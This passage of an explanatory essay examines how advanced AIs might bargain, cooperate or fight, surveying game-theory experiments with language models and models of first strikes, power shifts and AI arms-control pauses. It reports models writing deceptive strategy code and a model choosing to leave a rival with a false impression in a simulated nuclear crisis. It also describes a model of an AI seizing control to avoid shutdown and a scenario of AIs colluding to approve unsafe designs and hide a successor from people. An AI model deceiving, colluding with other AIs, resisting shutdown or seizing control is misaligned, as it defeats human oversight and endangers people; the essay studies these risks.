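Two parties can't guarantee this by sending messages to each other. Neither can read the other's list at the start and both can at the end, so some message must be the first that lets one side read the other's list. If B sends that message to A, B learns nothing from sending it, so A can read B's list while B still can't read A's. A can then stop sending messages. Sending messages simultaneously doesn't help, because A can wait for B's message before sending its own.

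The two sides can reduce the danger by exchanging the secrets gradually. Suppose each side encrypts its list with a 100-bit key, and they take turns revealing one bit of their keys and proving that the bit is correct. A side that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other has to try at most twice as many possible keys.

This works well only if the two sides have similar computing power. If A can try keys a thousand times faster than B, A can stop when it needs only an hour to find the rest of B's key, while B would still need at least six weeks to find the rest of A's. Superintelligences with very unequal resources could not safely exchange urgent secrets this way.

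A third party that both sides trust can solve the problem by collecting the two lists and releasing them only when it has both. In some designs, it steps in only if one side stops early, so most exchanges don't involve it. The sealed box for comparing copies of two AIs, described earlier, would do the same job. Without a third party, the impossibility matters a great deal when a single secret could decide a war, but little in a long series of small trades, where a cheat gains little and loses future business.

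### Communication standards for AI agents

Today's AI agents have standard ways to exchange messages, but these standards do little to prevent clashes. The best known is Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025 and transferred two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software.

Under Agent2Agent, each agent publishes a "card" that lists its name, provider, skills, network address and how other agents should log in. Another agent can read the card and send a request. The receiving agent may answer at once or open a numbered task. It then reports whether the task is in progress, waiting for more information, complete or failed, and sends back any results. A later version lets providers sign the cards so that others can detect forgeries.

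The standard is designed to let agents work together without revealing their internal memory, reasoning or tools, which suits rival companies. A signed card identifies the provider and gives its description of the agent, but it doesn't prove what code is running. That would require the kinds of checks discussed earlier. An agent can also report that a task is complete when it isn't.

Agent2Agent has no built-in way to make a credible commitment. An agent can accept a task and then abandon it without forfeiting a deposit, and the standard provides no court to appeal to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, goes somewhat further for shopping. It uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but payment companies and courts still have to settle it.

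Agent2Agent also has no general right-of-way rule like the one TCAS uses to break ties. Two agents could use Agent2Agent to tell each other that they both plan to change the same database at the same moment, but their developers would have to supply the rule for which one waits.

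## How today's AI systems behave towards one another

Researchers have had today's language models play the games that theorists study. These experiments can test whether AI systems reach the cooperative outcomes that are possible in theory, and how much the results depend on the details of the game.

### Reading and writing strategy programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could play games in which programs read each other's code, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* and credited Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with being first.

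The researchers first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when the researchers replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on those names. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

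This result is encouraging for cooperation between AIs that can't prove theorems about each other, but the task was easier than checking a treaty partner, because nobody had written the programs to fool a reader and anyone could have found the answer by running them. Even on this easier task, 88% falls short of the 98% needed when a single act of cheating could be fatal.

In the second experiment, copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the programs themselves. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Each player could read its opponent's last program before writing a new one. The researchers told some players to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. They ran every pairing ten times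 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

The deceptive players wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. They and the selfish players took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. The programs examined their opponents' code less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read any code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play.

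Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let the three types compete in simulated populations, as Duclaux and colleagues did with their programs. In the Coin Game, the selfish type displaced the other two from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, and deceptive players could survive even if they won individual matches by only a small margin.

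Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. The closest study to a repeat is *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), in which four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies were programs that responded to an opponent's moves but could not read its code. In simulated populations that began with four players of each type, the cooperative type took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral type narrowly came first in the other two, where its strategies nearly always cooperated with one another.

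Cooperation did worse in harsher conditions. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and one move in ten was a random mistake, the aggressive type took over in 52–77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 67% expected by chance from that starting mixture. Aggressive strategies also improved when the models criticised and rewrote their own work. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned about 60% as much as its cooperative strategies before rewriting and 91% afterwards. More careful strategic thinking may therefore shrink the advantage of cooperating. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that a separate study, with hundreds of agents, found that newer models made collective outcomes worse, but does not explain why the two studies disagree.

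### Single encounters, repeated play and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting self-interested models to cooperate. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games that, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, reward exploiting others. In single encounters, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

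The researchers then added mediators and contracts to the same games. A mediator was a trusted program that moved for any player who delegated to it, and it could cooperate or not depending on who else had delegated. A contract was a binding agreement to make payments that depended on the players' moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
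|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that simple strategies can sustain full cooperation between rational players under each of these arrangements. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used the arrangements. More information did not always help the models, which achieved 23% of the possible gain when the records also covered the past behaviour of a partner's own partners, and 32% when the records left this out.

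Competition between models raised these figures. In simulations where users switched to whichever model earned the most, repeated play, mediators and contracts all reached at least 99% of the possible gain. Without any of these arrangements, competition reduced the gain from 7% to 2%. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract and ran every mediator honestly. Two superintelligences would need their own ways to verify and commit to agreements before they could expect similar results.

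Some models cooperate much more when they meet the same partner repeatedly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas played only once.

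A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability, but cooperation also changed a great deal between generations of the same developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgraded its negotiating agent could therefore get one that cooperated much more or much less with its partners.

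The last round is a useful test because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so a partner would have had no warning from its earlier behaviour. Affonso's results for the strongest models are less certain than the rest, because those models faced only fixed strategies such as tit for tat and played each combination once. The games between models involved 16 models, most of them cheaper.

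### Markets, shared resources and bargaining

The instructions given to models can determine whether they compete or cooperate in a market. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for a resource, with each bidder receiving a share in proportion to its bid. Suppose there are two bidders and the whole resource is worth 2 to each. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but makes a profit of 0.9.

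Bidders told to consider only the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total profit over many rounds changed their behaviour slowly, and the result depended on their opening moves. In a third version, the bidders were told that everyone would gain by bidding less, and were instructed to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation. They approached the best joint result. Yao and colleagues describe a tendency to cooperate, but this prompt had already given the bidders the cooperative strategy, so the experiment is better evidence that models can carry out such a strategy than that they would think of it themselves.

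The bidders' extra profit also came from the seller, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2 when both bids drop from 0.5 to 0.1. A regulator might therefore call the same behaviour collusion.

Groups of models have had more trouble managing shared resources that can run out. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, agents share a renewable resource. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if the group takes too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in that test failed to preserve the resource. It also cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

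In Affonso's bargaining games between models, how much a model demanded had no clear link to how often it cooperated elsewhere. Average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Two average demands would add up to at most 102%, so clashes like the earlier one, where both sides demanded 60%, should be uncommon. If one did occur, these models might handle it badly, since the Center on Long-Term Risk remarks that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. That gives some support to DiGiovanni's worry that early AIs might rule out such improvements by mistake.

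### Whether models cooperate with their own kind

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested the earlier theory of similarity by telling nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest. A model might reason that it does better by cooperating if its opponent will probably copy its choice. Philosophers associate this reasoning with evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to view this theory more favourably, so such cooperation could become more common as models improve.

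Of the other three models, GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level, usually because it treated the opponent's move as something it couldn't affect. Yet in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations of repeated play, GPT-5.4 Mini produced the highest rate of cooperative takeovers of the four models. Calling a model cooperative is therefore informative only if the game is specified.

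The models were also bad at telling whether a similarity score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores even on a hard exam where their answers often differed. A hostile AI could exploit this by pretending to be similar to the model it is dealing with.

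Models from the same family sometimes work together better. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models coordinating without communication did better when they came from one family. In the joint tasks of *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with another Gemini model. Outside such experiments, many agents from a single developer coordinated in mid-2026 without anyone prompting them to.

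### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which pairing a model with a copy of itself did not prevent war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

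At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7% of their choices.

Three of the games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew about the replacement, and some players saw an advantage in this. In one case, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since its rival might take both as part of a single plan. Claude preferred to leave its rival with the wrong impression, so better communication would not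 have solved this problem.

The models' behaviour in calm periods did not reliably predict what they did later. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. This fits Leskelä's earlier point about good behaviour at low stakes.

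In the games between copies, one copy of Claude ordered a nuclear campaign against the other on the fifth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In both games, the copies generally believed each other's threats, so credibility alone did not determine whether they fought.

Payne's simulation may have encouraged aggression. The prompts described one leader as inclined to take risks and, in some scenarios, told a player that it might not get another opportunity. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the games were in English.

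Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, cite a finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. In their own study, they asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, and each model answered every version of a question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

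These rates look much lower than Payne's, but they count single answers, while Payne's count whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a small chance of recklessness in each decision can add up to a large one over a long crisis. For example, if a model had an independent 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would do so at least once in 79% of 15-turn games.

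### From language models to superintelligences

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in December 2026. The main difficulty, though, is that current models learned from human writing, which includes decades of research on tit for tat, many appeals to fairness and a large Cold War literature on the use of nuclear weapons. A model that plays tit for tat may have worked out that the strategy is effective, or it may be repeating what it has read. In the Coin Game, which has no such famous strategy to copy, the selfish players displaced the cooperative ones, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a good strategy for that game is also harder to express as a program. A superintelligence that learned mainly by competing with other AIs might not share our ideas about fairness or nuclear war.

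Today's models also resemble one another more than rival superintelligences might, which may make cooperation easier. Several of the experiments used copies of a single model, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. The resemblance could disappear if AIs redesigned themselves to pursue different goals, although designers who wanted cooperation might preserve it.

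The models also had nothing real to lose, and they may have treated a nuclear crisis as a story or a game to win. A system that faced its own destruction might be much more cautious, or it might be more willing to strike first. Running more of the same games would not show which is more likely.

The experiments are more useful for testing general claims. The models in CoopEval often missed cooperative equilibria that required only simple strategies, so capable systems do not always find such an equilibrium when one exists. The results also do not show a steady trend towards either cooperation or conflict. Newer models defect more in single encounters, but they cooperate almost fully when someone enforces their contracts and competition favours the models that use contracts well. Cooperation rose over successive generations of one developer's models and fell over those of another. If superintelligences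 vary in similar ways, whether they cooperate could depend as much on their developers' choices and the institutions around them as on their intelligence.

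## Enforcement when power shifts or a first strike is possible

Two superintelligences that stay separate have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. If they can't bind themselves in code, each will keep an agreement only while it gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Repeated interaction can make keeping it the better choice, because a party that cheats loses the other's future cooperation.

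Let δ be how much a side values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ), and the threat of permanent defection sustains it if δ is at least one third.

### When one betrayal ends the game

A threat to retaliate doesn't deter an attack that the victim wouldn't survive. Suppose A can destroy B in one move and win a prize worth *V*. A then keeps the agreement only if *V* is at most 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ is 0.9. If A values the prize at 100, as in the earlier example of a fatal cheat, δ must be at least 0.98.

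An attack is less tempting if it might fail. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 to A, so if failure would leave A with nothing, A attacks for a prize of 100 only if its chance of success is above 20%. Fear of being attacked makes attacking more tempting. If A thinks there is a 10% chance after each round that B will destroy it, the value of cooperation to A falls to about 10.5, and a much smaller prize is enough to tempt it. B can reason the same way about A.

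Patient agents are safer, as in these figures, only if the prize for defeating a rival is a fixed amount. Victory would more plausibly bring a benefit in every later round, such as control of all the available energy. If that benefit is worth *v* per round, A keeps the agreement only if *v* is at most 2, however patient A is.

Patience can even make an attack more attractive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns 1 per step and faces a 1% chance at each step that people will shut it down. It can seize control permanently by accepting a one-time loss. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, seizing control isn't worthwhile even when that loss is zero. If δ is 0.99, it is worthwhile for any loss up to almost 49. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is less plausible against a rival AI of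 similar strength than against people.

### A rival that is growing stronger

A can have a reason to attack even if B has never threatened it. Suppose the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war now with probability 0.7, but B is improving, so A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 in the second period. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and whoever wins a war now keeps the prize in both periods.

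1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total.
2. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A. If B dictates the terms, A gets no more than that.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks.

War leaves B with only 0.4 in total. Both sides would do better if A received 0.7 in each period, which would give A 1.4 and B 0.6. But in the second period B could take 0.9, so A has no reason to believe B's promise to accept 0.3. This commitment problem, which Powell regards as the common root of several kinds of war, arises even though neither side has a secret or has made a mistake.

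Whether A attacks in this example depends partly on who sets the later terms. If A could dictate them, it could claim 0.3 in the second period, because war would then be worth 0.7 to B. Peace would be worth up to 1.3 to A, so A wouldn't attack. But if the prize lasts for three periods and A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 after the first, war now is worth 1.8 to A and peace is worth at most 1.6, even if A sets the terms. Powell proves in general that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than peace would save.

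The size and speed of the shift both matter. In the two-period example, A would keep the peace if its later chance of winning were at least 0.3. When power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate the declining one through a series of small concessions. Economic growth usually changes the balance between states over years or decades, which leaves time for many of these. A superintelligence that could redesign itself in a week might overtake its rival before the two had agreed on the first concession.

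An advantage in striking first creates the same problem without any growth. In the earlier dispute, A wins a war with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15. If striking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of winning, A expects 0.65 from attacking first and B expects 0.4. These add up to 1.05, but the prize is worth only 1, so no division of it satisfies both. Powell explains that a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the opportunity to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent.

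Concessions can also shift power. If A gives B a data centre, B can use it to become stronger and demand another. Fearon proved that this need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because the rising side can take its gains gradually. War is a danger when a concession shifts the balance suddenly, as when one mountain pass decides who can invade. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of what the sides are fighting over, the balance has to shift by at least 25 percentage points to guarantee war. Such sudden shifts may be rare with territory, but an AI might gain one from a single discovery, such as a flaw in all of its rival's computers.

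### Giving up strength in advance

B could avoid the war by giving up some of its future strength. In the two-period example, B could hand A the whole first prize and scrap enough weapons to give A a 0.3 chance of winning later. A would then get 1.2, the same as from war, and B would get 0.8, twice what it would get from war. Chadefaux (2011) proves in *Bargaining over power* that a shift in power never causes war if both sides know all the relevant facts and can bargain over power itself. One of Chadefaux's examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fast-growing American navy and involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

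The proof has exceptions that matter for AI. A state can't give up knowledge or experience, and B could similarly destroy its chips and still know how to build better ones. Some capabilities come in indivisible units, such as a first nuclear weapon, so B may have to give up either too much or too little. Bargaining can also fail if the same resources provide both power and immediate benefits and the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. The two sides also have to measure the power they are trading. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one reason to expect conflict between AIs and people.

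B might instead try to show that it won't abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money on a goodwill gesture doesn't work, because an aggressive state would pay for it too. Such a state gains more than a peaceful one from reassuring its rivals, since it can dominate them later.

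A deposit that B loses only if it breaks its word is more promising. In the two-period example, B gains 0.2 by promising A 0.3 in the second period and then allowing it only 0.1, so a deposit worth more than 0.2 to B would make the promise credible. But Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Whoever holds the deposit must also be able to keep it from B once B is stronger.

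They also consider building AI systems that cannot dominate other countries, or that refuse to help do so. Other countries would have to verify this for every known system, rule out hidden ones, and make sure that no system helps build a less restrained successor. Rivals may need less reassurance if they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary.

### The lag-attack-defence model

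A first strike is tempting only if it is likely to work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein estimate its chances from three lengths of time:

- **Lag time** is how far the second AI's development trails the first's.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival.
- **Defence time** is how long an AI needs to prepare a defence that would stop such an attack.

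The leading AI can prevail if it can attack before its rival has caught up and prepared a defence. If the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, the leader has less than 18 days to strike, counting from when it could first start.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent each one with a bell curve. The table gives the averages for their two examples in arbitrary units of time, with standard deviations in brackets.

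| Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that the leader can prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.003 |

In the second example, an attack takes 12 units too long on average, and the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the leader would need a result at least 2.75 standard deviations better than average. If the lag were 27 instead of 15, the leader's chance of success would be one half.

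A cruder method needs only a ranking of the three times. The leader can prevail whenever either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defence to take about half as long as an attack might give these cases a total probability of 0.92. In the remaining cases the attack takes longest, but the leader can still win some of them. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 and the defence takes 5, the attack finishes a day before the rival's defence is ready. So 0.92 is a lower bound on the probability that the leader can prevail, though it follows from assumed beliefs and is not a forecast.

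The time an AI takes to become powerful cancels out because both AIs need it. Bostrom argued that this period matters because progress may speed up towards the end. If the last stage takes only three months, a project with a six-month lead can finish it before its rival begins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that such a gap could matter if an attack's success depended on relative strength, but in their model success depends only on who is ready first.

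#### Does the leader want to attack?

A leader that could win an attack may still do better by leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 0.6, and a failed attack is worth 0. Attacking has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation makes failure worth −10, the chance has to be above 96%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty, because a rival left alone may get in the leader's way or attack later. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the threat of retaliation. A weaker AI could deter an attack without a perfect defence if it had hidden weapons that would survive it and the leader knew they existed.

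#### Does the leader know that it leads?

If A thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, its chance of success falls sharply. An AI that is behind can win by attacking only if its attack time *plus* the lag is less than the leader's defence time. With the averages in the first row of the table, that would require 66 to be less than 3, so A's chance of winning is only about one half. Preparing an attack may also leave A defenceless if its rival strikes first, so defence becomes the more sensible choice.

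Additional rivals have a similar effect. If the leader had an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 66% of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks.

Secrecy about who is ahead can therefore prevent a first strike, although most theories of war treat secrecy as a danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reconcile these views by pointing out that information prevents war only if the sides can use it to reach a deal. If AIs could inspect each other but not make binding promises, an inspection that revealed who was ahead could make a first strike more likely.

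#### Could they make a deal instead?

The model assumes that AIs can't bind themselves to agreements. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions for peace, because the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving them. This is a good objection to ordinary promises, but it doesn't apply to AIs that can verify conditional commitments or build a common successor. The model is therefore most relevant to a period when AIs can already destroy each other but can't yet bind themselves. It also assumes that the first clash decides the conflict and that a completed defence stops every later attack.

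### An agreement that becomes harder to enforce

Two sides could agree to stop developing stronger AI, which would keep the gap between them fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that such a pause can still become less stable every month. Each side's computing power keeps growing, so a side that secretly resumes development can advance faster than it could have at the start of the pause.

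Gan's main example has two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. If the follower started cheating after both sides had kept the agreement for a year, it would need only 8.61 months to catch up.

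Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the other does and restarts its own programme. If the chance of timely discovery is *x*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*x*, which falls to 2.5 when *x* is about 32%. Above that, keeping the agreement is better.

Keeping *x* at 32% takes more frequent inspections as the time to respond shrinks, and both countries have to pay for them.

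| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, inspections use up the whole gain from cooperating, and both countries would rather race, even though they could still deter cheating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months. If they cost twice as much, it can't begin. The limit falls to 10.9 months if either there is a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips should therefore last longer.

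The countries can also extend the agreement by making it more valuable. If both do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and each can verify the other's, the limit moves to month 25.5.

Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for any agreement at the original inspection cost, but an agreement becomes possible at half that cost. Two superintelligences of similar strength would need very cheap, fast verification, even though neither would start with a lead.

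The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan instead uses the much higher disaster risks from the scenario on which the model is based, the leader at first prefers being overtaken to restarting a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is then sustainable only until month 10.4. The main example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that waits until the end to restart still reaches the most advanced stage first.

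A 32% chance of discovery deters cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. An AI that expected to be destroyed if the other side cheated successfully would want that chance to be lower. Reducing it to 5%, even at the start of the pause, would take about 4.5 times as much inspection as either country in the example would pay for.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

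Anything that lengthens attack time or shortens defence time makes a first strike less likely to work. An AI could lengthen attack time by spreading its computers over many places, running different software on them and keeping backups offline. It could shorten its defence time by finding and repairing flaws automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour research on automatic repair partly because it would also help people resist a hostile AI.

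When an attacker and a defender both search harder for software flaws, either one can benefit. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have repaired one of the attacker's 10, leaving 9 to exploit. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 left. If each finds 99, the attacker has about one. Extra searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A superintelligence might search thoroughly enough for defence to win, but only if new flaws don't enter its software as fast as it repairs old ones.

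The best evidence from 2026 comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a few large American companies early access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

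That fall is less dramatic than it sounds, because the companies found many more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the repairs. Defence can be slow even when a flaw is known. Mosk cites a finding that a previously unknown flaw stays unrepaired for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34, after someone detects an attack on it.

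The same model is also a capable attacker. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests between AIs, in which defending agents repaired 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents gained entry through 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion. A superintelligence defending itself against destruction would have to meet this stricter standard.

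Attackers have a clear advantage in some areas. For example, they can hide a new flaw in what looks like a helpful repair, and research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) estimates that this costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it. Automated defences caught only about 62% of such attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published before Project Glasswing began, concluded that it was uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that the balance depends partly on who has access to the models.

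Speeding up one part of a defence may not be enough. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both attackers and the repair of known flaws. Finding new flaws then becomes the defenders' bottleneck, and the number of successful attacks grows without limit.

In the lag-attack-defence model, AI that speeds up attack and defence equally makes the weaker side less secure unless the lag also shrinks. In the example where the leader had a 0.003 chance of being able to win, halving both times reduces the attack time to 15 and the defence time to 1.5. If the lag stays at 15, the leader's chance rises above 0.5.

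Project Glasswing avoided this problem by giving defenders the strongest model first. A leading superintelligence would have little reason to do the same for a rival. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that countries defending their networks with foreign AI face a similar risk, since the supplier can withdraw access. A trailing AI would need defences it could build and run without the leader's help.

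## Agreements among AIs that leave humans out

If two AIs make a treaty that works, neither has to spend much effort guarding against the other, and both are free to take what they want from anyone who isn't a party to it. Yudkowsky expects AIs to do this to people. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with people, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

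The essay also argues against using AIs to police each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could bind itself to give half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves, and to people this looks like an independent endorsement. The designer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker could confirm from the code that the new AI will divide the universe between them. This would be the joint successor described earlier, built without people's knowledge.

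In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares find it plausible that a single AI will dominate from the start. If there are several, they think the AIs could coordinate, build a common successor or fuse their minds without including humans.

### Why people might be left out

The argument assumes that people would have little to offer. Orangutans have skills that humans lack, but hardly anyone needs to pay for those skills, and people have cleared much of the forest where orangutans live. Unlike orangutans, people could understand an AI's offer and make promises in return, but that helps only if they have something to sell that an AI can't produce more cheaply.

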